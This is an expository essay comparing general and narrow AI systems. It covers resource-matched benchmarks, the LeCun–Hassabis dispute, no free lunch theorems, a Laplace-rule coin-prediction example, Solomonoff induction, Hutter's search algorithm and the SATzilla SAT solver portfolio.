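# General AI against narrow AI, and the role of specialised modules in intelligence

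## The question and the terms of the comparison

Some artificial intelligence systems do one job and others do many. A chess engine only plays chess. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude drafts letters, translates, solves equations and will also play chess on request. The obvious worry is that any system that can do many things must do each of them worse than a system that does only that thing. A hospital faces this question when choosing between a medical language model and a general one, and so does a laboratory with a fixed computing budget.

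A related question is whether general intelligence is itself made up of specialised parts. The human brain has areas that respond mainly to faces or to written words, and some large AI models have parts that handle only some of the inputs. If general ability is largely a collection of narrow abilities, a choice between general and narrow AI may be a poor way to frame the question.

### Systems, methods and modules

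A general system is a single system that performs many different kinds of task. It need not have human-level skill or be able to do everything. A narrow system is designed or trained for one task or a group of closely related tasks. Both terms describe a finished system by what it does.

A general method is a learning procedure that people can apply to many problems, even if each trained copy handles only one. AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind, is the usual example. Its learning procedure produced strong players of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but each trained copy plays only its own game. AlphaZero is therefore a success for generality only in its learning method.

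A module is a part of a larger system that does one kind of job and can be used or damaged largely separately from the rest. A system with several modules needs a selector, which assigns each input to a module. In a neural network (a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training), engineers call the selector a router. A system made entirely of narrow modules and a selector still counts as general if it performs many kinds of task.

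### Three ways to lose

Suppose two teams write software to transcribe handwritten parish registers. One program does only that. The other, a general program, learns transcription along with many other tasks. The invented scores below are the percentage of lines each program transcribes correctly after a given amount of training.

| Units of computing spent on training | Narrow program | General program |
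|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 |
| 10 | 94 | 85 |
| 100 | 95 | 97 |

To lose can mean to have the lower best score, regardless of the resources used. By that standard the narrow program loses, 95 to 97. It can also mean to score lower with the same resources, in which case the general program loses at 1 unit and at 10, but wins at 100. Or it can mean to reach the same score later or with more resources. The general program loses on resources, because it needs more than the 10 units with which the narrow program reaches 94. But it may still be available sooner. If the narrow team needs two years to design its program and the general program is already on sale, an archive that would be content with a score of 85 can have it today.

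The comparison also depends on how the units are counted. The same 100 units that took the general program to 97 also covered its training on, say, forty-nine other tasks. Split equally among all fifty, that is 2 units for transcription, and with 2 units the narrow program reaches somewhere between 90 and 94. An archive that only wants its registers read could fairly object to splitting the units this way, because it has no use for the other forty-nine tasks.

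### What a comparison has to state

Anyone who claims that one kind of system beat the other should therefore report the training data (the examples each system learned from), the training compute (the total calculation used for learning), the compute used for each answer, and whether either system could use tools.

It is hard to hold both data and compute equal, because fixing one often changes the other. *Accordion* (2026) compares a single model that can run at several depths, using more or less compute on each answer, with separate models that each train for one depth. These separate models specialise in a depth rather than a task, but matching resources raises the same problem. When every model trained on 80 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), the shared model came close to the specialists. However, a specialist for the deepest setting uses more compute per token, so matching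 total compute leaves it with fewer tokens to learn from. In that comparison, the shared model beat it by 0.0068 nats, a unit of prediction error. The gap is too small to settle much, but "equal resources" can evidently mean at least two things, equal data or equal compute.

Comparisons often equalise neither the amount of data nor the number of training updates. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) compares four small specialist planners with one trained on the pooled data. All five have 1,505 adjustable parameters and made 100 passes through their data. But each specialist had 1,080 or 1,800 training coordinates and received 500 or 800 updates, while the pooled planner had 5,760 coordinates and received 2,300 updates. When each specialist was tested on the 24 cases closest to its own training, three tied with the pooled planner and one solved two fewer cases. The specialists needed less computing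 time, but the paper rightly does not conclude from this that specialisation is more efficient or better.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) shows the reverse imbalance. It compares a very large general model for science with Biology-Instruction, a specialist model. Both were trained on the same underlying biological data, which the general model's developers reworded into more fluent text for their model. The general model scored 78.14 to the specialist's 2.57 on a protein fluorescence task, and 72.70 to 19.79 on an enzyme function task. It wins by a wide margin on best score, but these results don show which model would do better with equal compute, because the general model is also much larger. Its developers credit both its size and its general reasoning, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

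A specialist can be cheaper per answer than a general model even where their scores are close. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) describes vision models that train on data from the one space where they will work. A small one could outperform two general vision models, DINOv2 and 4M-21, whose network takes four times as long to run. But each new space needs its own training, so the specialist saves money overall only after it has given enough answers to recover that cost. If cost is proportional to running time, the specialist saves three quarters of the general model's cost on every answer. A specialist whose training costs as much as 3 million general answers would then break even after 4 million answers.

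*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) goes further and builds cost into the meaning of "best". It proposes to choose the model *M* that maximises

$$\frac{P_{\text{domain}}(M)}{E(M) + \lambda\, C(M)}$$

where *P* is performance in the chosen field, *E* is the energy that the model consumes over its life, *C* is its economic cost and *λ* sets how heavily cost counts. This is a fair way to express the complaint that most users do not need maximal generality. As written, though, the ratio has no floor. A model with half the score at a tenth of the cost wins by a factor of five, which nobody would accept in a program that looks for tumours. The surrounding text does ask for expert-level performance, and the formula would need that as a separate condition.

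A language model that is allowed to use a chess engine as a tool and play its moves will play as well as the engine. Whether this counts as a win for the general system depends on the rules of the contest.

### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI quarrelled in public over whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks humans play terribly because, unlike machines, they lack the memory to search through the tree of possible moves.

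Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis made the weaker claim that the architecture of brains and large AI models could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

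Hassabis conceded that any finite, practical system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. LeCun, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, called the disagreement largely semantic and conceded that the brain is in theory Turing complete, meaning that with unlimited time and memory it could carry out any computation a computer can. He added that it would be hopelessly inefficient at most of them, and that it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions. For example, even ten binary signals have 1,024 possible combinations, so there are 2^1024 possible rules for answering yes or no to them, a number with 309 digits.

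Given both concessions, little of the disagreement is about which system performs better at a given task. Hassabis was talking about what an architecture can learn, which is a property of a method, while LeCun's chess example was about how well already trained players play. Both accept that a finite system specialises somewhat, and neither quantified the drawbacks of breadth.

### The argument that specialisation wins

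Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) soon set out LeCun's side of the dispute more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They repeat the claim that humans are specialists. They are more reluctant than LeCun had been in December to accept Turing completeness, which they call "far from an obvious fact" and grant only for the sake of argument. They also reject most existing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that a definition covering every computable task sets an impossible standard, while one covering only what humans can do should not be called "general". Their criticism does not apply to the modest sense of the word, one system that does many kinds of task, because that sense requires neither every task nor the full human range.

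Their case for specialisation has four main premises.

1. No free lunch: no single learning algorithm works best on every problem, so an algorithm does well on a class of problems by making assumptions that fit that class.
2. Finite resources: a system that spends limited energy on a few tasks has more for each than a system that spreads the same energy over many. With infinitely many tasks, the share of each approaches zero.
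3. Negative transfer: training on several tasks can help when they share structure, but when they compete for the same capacity, or push the network's connection strengths in opposite directions, training on one makes the system worse at another.
4. The record: AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, made dramatic gains with an architecture and training specific to that problem.

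From these they infer that an AI that has to fold laundry as well as predict how proteins fold will probably not match a protein specialist. They also cite the finding in ecology that an organism with traits for many environments seldom has the ideal combination for any one of them, and note that competition removes firms that fall short in their own market. They add that planning is intractable in the worst case, but that an agent dealing with a restricted set of goals and environments can avoid that case.

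Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate an objection from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods which use more computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. They agree with Sutton. They expect that builders of protein software will need to know less and less about proteins, but that the software will still gain from working only on proteins. Their argument defends narrow systems without rejecting general methods. In place of AGI, they propose the goal of "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any human task and can also take up useful tasks beyond the human range. They would measure it by how fast it acquires a new skill, which is much closer to time of arrival than to best score.

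They predict that the general system will fall short at folding proteins and laundry "unless it internally recovers specialization", for instance through routing, modules or dedicated submodels. They see the use of models that route each query to part of the network as an acknowledgement that uniform sharing has limits. They may be right, but such a system still folds both the proteins and the laundry, so it is general by the definition given earlier. By allowing this exception, they concede much of the question of whether one system can do both jobs as well as two.

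The sharpest statement of the case for narrow AI is a forum post, *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, entered for a prize that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered for arguments about the future of AI. The post offers a bet that 1,000 different narrow networks will outperform a single AGI, given equal training data, compute and memory, and a real business or military objective. The reasons given are that the general system needs longer training and more checks on its behaviour, answers more slowly and uses far more computation. The post supports this with broad remarks about nature and industry, but no measurements. The bet usefully specifies what must be equal, but not whether the thousand networks share one budget or get one each, which is a thousandfold difference. It also leaves open who decides which network takes which job. If a program decides, the thousand networks and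 their selector begin to look like a general system with modules.

### Two replies

One reply is that a general system can choose or build the specialist. Another forum post, *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, grants that a dedicated algorithm would probably do better on any single problem with the same resources, but points out that nobody has said how much better. If the gap is large, one can add resources and combine all the dedicated algorithms into one. The combined algorithm can match the specialists' scores, but only by using more resources than each of them, so it doesn't answer the claim that a general system loses when resources are equal.

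Another approach is to build a specialist on demand. *Model of Models* (2026) studies a system that produces a specialist network for each new task, a method it calls emission, and compares it with other ways of adapting on six tasks. Emission does better on some of these tasks but not on others. The comparisons use the same specialist architecture, number of examples and mix of test questions. They do not automatically equalise the number of practice tasks each learner has seen beforehand, so the paper adds one comparison, on sine curves, that does. A system that builds specialists has usually done a lot of preparation, which a fair comparison has to count.

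The other reply is that a general learner can match the specialist without a collection of experts or outside tools. According to *what are the no free lunch theorems*, such a learner has to do well only in our universe, which has a great deal of structure to exploit, rather than on all conceivable problems.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem that makes this reply precise. A model has excess loss on a task if its internal representation merges situations that the task requires it to tell apart, which makes its next-token predictions worse than they could have been. Under the theorem, a generalist with zero excess loss on an equal mixture of *T* tasks also has zero excess loss on each of them, so it matches every specialist on the specialist's own task. This is because a model that keeps every distinction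 that matters anywhere in the mixture also keeps every distinction that matters for each task. A specialist can safely discard distinctions that only other tasks need, but it then does worse than the generalist on any workload that includes those tasks.

So breadth by itself need not reduce accuracy. But the theorem assumes a generalist that has already reached zero excess loss, and the finite-resources premise gives reason to doubt that a real one can. The dispute is about how far a learner with limited data falls short of zero excess loss, and how quickly that shortfall shrinks.

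## Predicting a coin: a general learner against a fixed rule

A pocket calculator is enough to measure how far a general learner falls short of a specialist at predicting a biased coin, and how quickly it catches up. Both are hard to measure with a large model. The specialist is a rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73%. The generalist starts with no information about the coin and learns from the flips. A theorem from the 1990s is often read as settling the comparison before the first flip.

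### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that no learning algorithm outperforms any other on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, an online overview, lists the conditions: the labels contain no errors, the score is the share of wrong answers, and only inputs outside the training data count.

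Suppose four inputs, A, B, C and D, each have the label 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of A, B and C and has to guess the label of D. If it sees 0, 1, 1, exactly two of the 16 labellings fit, 0110 and 0111, so either guess is right in one and wrong in the other. The same holds for the other seven combinations it might see. Whatever its method, the learner therefore gets D right in 8 of the 16 labellings.

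Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners, holds back part of the training data and picks the learner that makes the fewest errors on it. Wolpert considered "anti-cross-validation", which picks the learner with the most errors. His theorem implies that the two methods do equally well when averaged over all problems. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for optimisation, the search for the input that gives a function its best value. Averaged over all possible functions, every search method does equally well.

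A program designed for one task also does no better than chance when averaged over all 16 labellings, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to a general learner. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, criticises the use of the theorem to argue that one model can't be the best at everything, and says its lesson is that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions. Such assumptions are usually called inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some patterns over others before it has seen the data.

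The complaint applies to Wolpert's theorem but not to every no free lunch theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a textbook version without averaging. In this version, for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner gets everything right. This is closer to what Goldfeder and colleagues need when they use no free lunch as a premise for specialisation. But it only guarantees that such a task exists among all conceivable tasks, and it could be one that nobody will ever meet.

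In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show that the same counting argument applies to learning which assumptions to make. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed table that assigns one of 19 responses to each of 19 inputs. A creature survives the day if its response equals that day's input. After three days, with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor responds correctly to those three. But if the first population contained all possible tables equally often, the survivors have only a one in 19 chance of responding correctly to a new input on day four. Selection produces creatures that respond to new inputs better than chance only if the starting population already leans towards the right kind of table. Ebtekar and colleagues think that in nature it does, because simple mechanisms arise by chance more often than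 complicated ones.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, used the no free lunch theorem in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", to argue against the idea that an AI could rapidly make itself far more intelligent than people. He wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that we know this "for a fact" from the theorem, because no problem-solving algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. He added that every intelligent system we know is highly specialised, whether a Go program in playing Go, an octopus in being an octopus or a human in being human.

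Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts the theorem but denies that it matters here. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next flip, and nobody could do better than 50-50 at predicting it. In our universe, a thousand heads are very good evidence that the next flip will be heads too. Yudkowsky also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it for limits on AI was "not a promising sign".

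Yudkowsky uses "general" in a modest sense: one method is more general than another if it works on a wider range of the problems that tend to arise in our universe. Humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, though neither evolved there, because the human way of learning from experience still works on the Moon. It would fail in a world where the future bore no relation to the past. Yudkowsky uses the coin to show the drawback of a more general method.

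### A hundred flips

His general learner is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

The predicted probability of heads is 1/2 before the first flip and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The formula follows from treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely at the start.

A standard way to compare the two rules is to score each flip as $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where *p* is the probability the rule gave to the actual outcome. Lower totals are better. An outcome given probability one half scores 1 bit, one given a quarter scores 2, and one given certainty scores 0. The fixed rule scores 0.454 bits for each head and 1.889 for each tail.

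| Flips | Heads | Rule fixed at 73% (bits) | Laplace's rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73 | 84.1 | 87.3 |
| 1,000 | 730 | 841.5 | 846.3 |
| 100 | 7 | 178.9 | 40.6 |

On the coin the specialist was made for, Laplace's rule is 3.2 bits worse than the specialist over 100 flips and 4.8 bits worse over 1,000. The gap falls from 3.8% to 0.6% of the specialist's total. On a coin that lands heads 7 times in 100, the specialist is 138 bits worse than Laplace's rule, and it will keep losing at the same rate with further flips because it can't learn.

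Much of the gap on the first coin opens early. After ten flips with seven heads, it is already about 1.5 bits, compared with a specialist's total of about 9. Yudkowsky remarks that knowing the 73% in advance is worth little unless your survival depends heavily on the first flips, and these figures support this.

### Why the gap stays small

Laplace's rule gives any particular sequence of *n* flips with *h* heads the probability

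$$\frac{h!\,(n-h)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{h}},$$

where the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{h}$ is the number of different orders in which *h* heads can fall among *n* flips. Its total cost is therefore

$$\log_2(n+1)+\log_2\binom{n}{h}.$$

A fixed rule always gives heads the same probability *θ*, so it gives each sequence with *h* heads the probability $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$. There are $\binom{n}{h}$ such sequences, and their probabilities sum to at most 1, so each one is at most $1/\binom{n}{h}$. The fixed rule therefore needs at least $\log_2\binom{n}{h}$ bits, and Laplace's rule needs at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits more than the fixed rule.

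This is a bound on regret, which is how much worse a learner does in total than the best fixed rule would have done on the same data. The bound is 6.7 bits for 100 flips and 10.0 bits for 1,000. It holds for every sequence, even one that an opponent has chosen to make the learner perform badly. The worst case is a coin that always lands heads, where a rule fixed at 100% has zero loss and Laplace's rule has a loss of the full $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. On the coin with 7 heads in 100, the best fixed rule is 7%, which has a loss of 36.6 bits, so the regret is only 4.0 bits.

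Whether three bits of regret is small depends on the stakes. Suppose two gamblers each start with £1 and bet at even odds on all 100 flips. On each flip, they split all their money between heads and tails in proportion to their rule's probabilities. With 73 heads, the gambler who knew the coin's bias ends up with about £59,000 and the one who used Laplace's rule with about £6,500, because each bit of regret halves the final fortune. Both do very well, but the specialist's knowledge would be worth a lot of money in any business where gains compound.

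A learner can start with some of that knowledge and still revise it. Chollet had asked whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would even learn to use its eight limbs. Yudkowsky replied that our motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, might be like the rule fixed at 73%, or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. This second learner also starts at 73%. On 100 flips with 73 heads, its loss is 84.6 bits, only half a bit more than the fixed rule's. On 100 flips with 7 heads, its loss is 110.7 bits, compared with 178.9 for the fixed rule and 40.6 for a learner that starts with no expectations. By then its estimate has fallen from 73% to 40%, and after 1,000 flips with 70 heads it would be down to 13%. A wrong starting estimate therefore adds to the learner's loss, but the extra loss per flip shrinks as the learner sees more flips,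 while the fixed rule's stays the same.

### From one kind of pattern to every computable pattern

Laplace's rule is itself rather narrow. Its total depends only on the number of heads and tails, not their order. If a coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails for 100 flips, a child would see the pattern, but the rule's total is 103 bits, 3 more than for blind guessing.

A learner can predict a wider range of sequences well by mixing rules. For example, it can start with half the weight on Laplace's rule and half on a rule for alternating flips, predict with their weighted average, and shift weight towards whichever rule has been predicting better. The mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that either rule gives it, so its total is at most 1 bit above that of the better rule. In general, the mixture's total exceeds that of a rule with starting weight *w* by at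 most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. With equal weights, this limit is 10 bits for 1,024 rules and about 20 for a million, so a learner can include many specialised rules without needing much more data.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, extends the mixture to every possible computer program and gives a program of *K* bits the weight $2^{-K}$. If a computable rule generates the data and the shortest program for it is *K* bits long, then by the same argument the expected total excess of Solomonoff induction over the true rule is at most roughly *K* bits, however long the data run. For a 500-bit rule, that is at most about 500 bits over a million predictions, or an average of 0.0005 bits per prediction.

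The bound is only rough because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the bound by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages, but this constant can be large. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it becomes large precisely in comparisons with specialised methods that exploit background information. A weather model, for example, contains a great deal of physics and geography, and for a learner that starts from nothing, the bits needed to encode all of it add to the bound.

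Their remedy is to give the general learner access to everything its designers can already look up, such as software libraries, data sets and the web, and to favour programs that are short given that access. They prove that, apart from a small constant, a rival can then predict better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the general learner could not access. The specialist's advantage in prediction therefore seems to come from what its builders knew rather than from being narrow, and it disappears if a general learner has the same knowledge.

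No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Averaging over all programs requires knowing what each will eventually output, and some run forever without producing the next symbol. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. A computer can approach the right average by running more programs for longer, but we can never tell how close it is.

A more direct argument also shows that no computable learner can be competitive with every computable rule. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing the outcome to which it gives the lower probability. The predictor's loss is then at least 1 bit on every flip. Yet the sequence follows a computable rule, because a program can run the predictor and do the opposite, and a specialist using that rule would have no loss. For Laplace's rule, if we choose heads whenever the odds are even,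 this method produces the alternating sequence on which the rule did so badly.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) concludes that this classical theory of program length is philosophically relevant but not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning. Ebtekar and colleagues are more hopeful and expect the ideal to be a useful baseline for real systems. They also see preliminary evidence that today's large AI systems roughly approximate it.

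### Hutter's algorithm and the price in computation

Beyond prediction, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a single general program for problems with an exact specification, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The program seems to leave specialised programs with almost no advantage. Given any correct method for a problem, even a slow one, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest method that is provably correct and provably fast, plus some extra terms, even if nobody has discovered that method yet.

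The program divides its time between three processes. The first gets 10% of the time and searches through all possible mathematical proofs for any that shows another program gives the same answers as the slow method within a stated time limit. When it finds one, it adds that program to a list. The second process, also with 10%, works out each listed program's time limit for the current problem and keeps track of the program with the lowest. The third gets the remaining 80% and runs that program for 1 step, then 2, then 4, doubling the number of steps until a run finishes.

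The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Suppose the best program needs *t* steps. Because the allowance doubles with each run, the last run may be allowed up to 2*t* steps, and the earlier, abandoned runs together add at most another 2*t*. The total is at most 4*t* steps, which at 80% of full speed take as long as 5*t* steps at full speed.

The full bound on the running time for an input *x* is

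$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\,\text{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p,$$

where *p* is the fast program, $t_p(x)$ its time limit, and $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ the time it takes to calculate that limit. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on the input, so for long enough inputs the factor of 5 is nearly all that remains.

But $c_p$ includes the time spent searching for the proof, and the number of candidate proofs doubles with every bit of length. Hutter's formula for it begins with $40\cdot 2^{l+1}$, where *l* is the length in bits of the proof that the fast program is correct. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, about a line and a half of plain text, that is roughly $10^{303}$ steps. A machine performing $10^{18}$ steps a second since the Big Bang would not yet have reached $10^{36}$. The other constant, $d_p$, also grows exponentially with the length of the fast program. Hutter calls his bounds for both "tremendous",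 and presents the result partly as a warning about how large an ignored constant can be. He adds that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, which would include most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

### Real data and the theorem

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people actually have resemble one another enough for a single learner to handle many of them. As evidence, they measure how far the labels in real data sets can be compressed. If a data set has ten classes, writing down each label directly takes about 3.3 bits. Another way to record the labels is to store a trained classifier and the information needed to correct its predictions. If this takes fewer bits in total, the labels have structure. Random labels can almost never be compressed, since the chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by even 100 bits is below one in $10^{29}$. Goldblum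 and colleagues compressed the labels of most of their tabular data sets, and of two standard image collections, far below the direct length. They conclude, with extremely high confidence, that such labels are nothing like a random draw from all possible labellings.

Their second experiment was meant to show that learners share this preference for structure even outside their own field. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on the images. Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related. The neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, but the network still learned to predict the labels well. A mathematical guarantee based only on how compressible the trained network was accounted for most of its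 accuracy. This is good evidence that an architecture made for one field can be useful in another. It does not establish that the network would match a method designed for tables, which is the comparison an advocate of specialisation would want.

They write that there is a valid discussion to have about inductive biases, but that the no free lunch theorems "should play no part" in it. They recommend learners that can represent almost anything and have a mild preference for simple answers. In one demonstration they combined a small image network, which does better on small data sets, with a large one, which does better on large data sets, and added a penalty for departing from the small one. The combination did well on both, but it required training both networks, so the general learner again needed more computation.

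Three later papers take up the argument. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) accepts the objection that real data are not spread evenly over all possibilities, and proves a no free lunch theorem for uneven distributions. Its key quantity is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. This can correspond to far fewer cases than are possible in principle, so learning is still limited in a structured world, but much less severely.

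Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, criticise the appeal to simplicity. A hypothesis that is short in one language may be long in another, so there is no neutral fact about which hypotheses are simple. They know of no theorem that connects success on new data with the simplicity of an individual model, as opposed to the limited flexibility of a whole class of models. In their view, explaining the success of machine learning by adding that the world is simple relies on a strong metaphysical assumption. They sketch other ways to complete the explanation, such as looking at how people collect and organise data or making assumptions field by field, but endorse none.

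Ebtekar and colleagues say they "do not disagree" with Goldblum and colleagues, but ask what the low complexity is relative to. An argument from past success also has the problem of the 19 inputs, since an assumption's success so far does not prove that it will work on the next problem.

These are serious objections to the explanation of why general learners succeed. They give much less support to the claim that specialists must win, because a specialist's assumptions also rest on past experience and are no better proven. Anyone who trusts a program that has predicted airline delays for ten years is also relying on past experience without proof that it will hold in the future.

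### What remains of the specialist's advantage

In theory, then, a general learner can come very close to a specialist's performance with a bounded and often small amount of extra data. The extra computation required ranges from trivial to impossible. Laplace's rule needs two counters and a division, whereas Solomonoff induction cannot be computed. Practical learners lie somewhere in between, and no theorem discussed here determines where. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend their regret bound as a target for general systems "at least when their compute budget greatly exceeds that of an expert", which is a major limitation for anyone with a fixed budget.

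The specialist's head start should matter most where data are scarce or early mistakes are serious. A hospital that sees a rare disease four times a year has only eight cases after two years, so it is still at the stage of the first ten flips, and it can't dismiss errors on those patients as a temporary part of learning. A company that predicts millions of clicks a day passes that stage almost immediately.

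None of this affects the argument from finite resources. The no free lunch theorem is about numbers of labellings and correct guesses, not energy, memory or network capacity. Laplace's rule needs two counters for one coin and a hundred for fifty coins. If a machine has room for only ten counters, its predictions for some of the coins will be less accurate, however regular those coins are. That loss of accuracy would be due to breadth, but its size depends on how much the tasks can share, and one can find that out only by measuring.

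## Logic solvers: a program that chooses among specialised programs

Logic solvers allow this kind of measurement. Since the 1990s, programmers have entered them in public contests where every solver gets the same problems and the same time limit. Some winners did little solving of their own and mainly chose which other program to run.

### The satisfiability problem

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and at least one of the alternatives in each clause must be true. For example, the clauses "A or B", "not A or B" and "not B or C" are all true if B and C are true, whatever A is. If we add "not B or not C", no choice makes all four clauses true. The first two clauses require B to be true, so the third requires C to be true, but the new one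 requires C to be false.

With 300 variables there are about $10^{90}$ combinations, so solvers need ways to avoid trying them all. Engineers translate scheduling, planning and the checking of hardware and software designs into SAT, which makes a fast solver valuable.

Tree-search solvers set one variable at a time, back up when a clause fails, and can prove that a formula has no solution. Local-search solvers start with a value for every variable and keep changing values to reduce the number of failed clauses. They can't prove that a formula has no solution, but they are the only practical method for some hard formulas that have one.

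In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) ran seven solvers on formulas from earlier competitions. The table gives results for four of them, as a percentage of the formulas that at least one of the seven solved within 1,200 seconds.

| Solver | Random | Handmade | Industrial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85 | 80 | 42 | 73 |
| Minisat 2.0 | 62 | 73 | 76 | 69 |
| Eureka | 40 | 59 | 84 | 57 |
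| Kcnfs06 | 81 | 33 | 13 | 50 |

March_dl04 is the best choice for anyone who wants just one solver, but it solves only half as many industrial formulas as Eureka. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice asked which algorithm to run on a given problem, a question now known as the algorithm selection problem. Xu and colleagues note that people usually answer it by always using the solver with the best average performance, which leads them to neglect solvers that are poor on average but excellent on particular formulas.

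### How SATzilla works

SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, in case the formula is easy. On random formulas, running March_dl04 for five seconds solved 47.8%, and running a local-search solver for two seconds then solved 28.8% of the rest.

If the formula is still unsolved, SATzilla computes up to 48 features of it. These include the numbers of variables and clauses, how often each variable appears, and how much progress some very short trial searches make. It then predicts how long each solver *s* would take on the formula *x*:

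$$\log \hat t_s(x)=\mathbf{w}_s\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}(x).$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\phi}(x)$ is a list of selected features and products of pairs of features, and $\mathbf{w}_s$ is a list of weights fitted to that solver's past run times. SATzilla predicts the logarithm of the run time because run times range from milliseconds to weeks. It then runs the solver with the lowest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it runs the one with the next-lowest predicted time. If the features take more than 60 seconds to compute, it runs a backup solver that its designers chose in advance.

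The prediction also uses an estimate of whether the formula has a solution, because run times are easier to predict separately for formulas with and without one. This estimate was right for 94% of random formulas but only 70% of handmade ones.

More solvers are not always better. The version for random formulas used only three of the seven, because each extra solver is another one that SATzilla might choose by mistake. The training data came from running seven solvers on 4,811 formulas, with a limit of 1,200 seconds for each run, which is at most 468 days of computing on one processor. Other people had spent years developing the solvers.

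### Results in competition

In the 2007 SAT Competition, SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze against more than 30 solvers. The time it spent on trial runs and computing features counted towards its total, so it had no extra computing time per answer. Its golds were for random formulas overall, handmade formulas overall, and handmade formulas without a solution. But local-search specialists took all three medals for random formulas with a solution. SATzilla's main choice excluded such solvers, because on any formula without a solution they would run until the time limit without producing an answer.

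The versions of SATzilla that won medals were each trained on only one category of formula, random or handmade, so the selectors were themselves specialists. A third version, trained on all three categories, solved more formulas across them than any other entrant, including the two medal-winning versions. It could only run as a demonstration because the source code of one of its solvers was not public. In Xu and colleagues' own tests on the mixed set, a selector averaged 159 seconds, compared with 389 for the best single solver.

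Xu and colleagues built a version of the selector for industrial formulas too late to enter the competition, and compared it with the 2007 medallists in a simulated one. It solved 87% of the formulas, while the best medallist solved 82%. But it came third of the five on the competition's own scoring, which also rewards speed and divides points among the solvers that succeed. It scored 29,552 points to Minisat07's 34,088.

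SATzilla won further prizes in 2009 and 2012, according to *GraSS* (2024), and another selector outperformed it in 2011. The 2012 SAT Challenge had a separate track for portfolio solvers, which combine several solvers. The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* now allow pure portfolios of solvers by different groups only in the cloud-computing track, because the competition is meant to encourage better core methods. The organisers did not hold that track in 2025.

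The shortage of portfolios among recent winners is therefore not evidence that selection has stopped working. SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025) explains that the description of that year's parallel winner is titled "MallobSat naps", where "naps" stands for "not a portfolio solver". Another contest, SMT-COMP (2025), which is for solvers that handle arithmetic and other theories as well as pure logic, still accepts portfolios in its parallel track.

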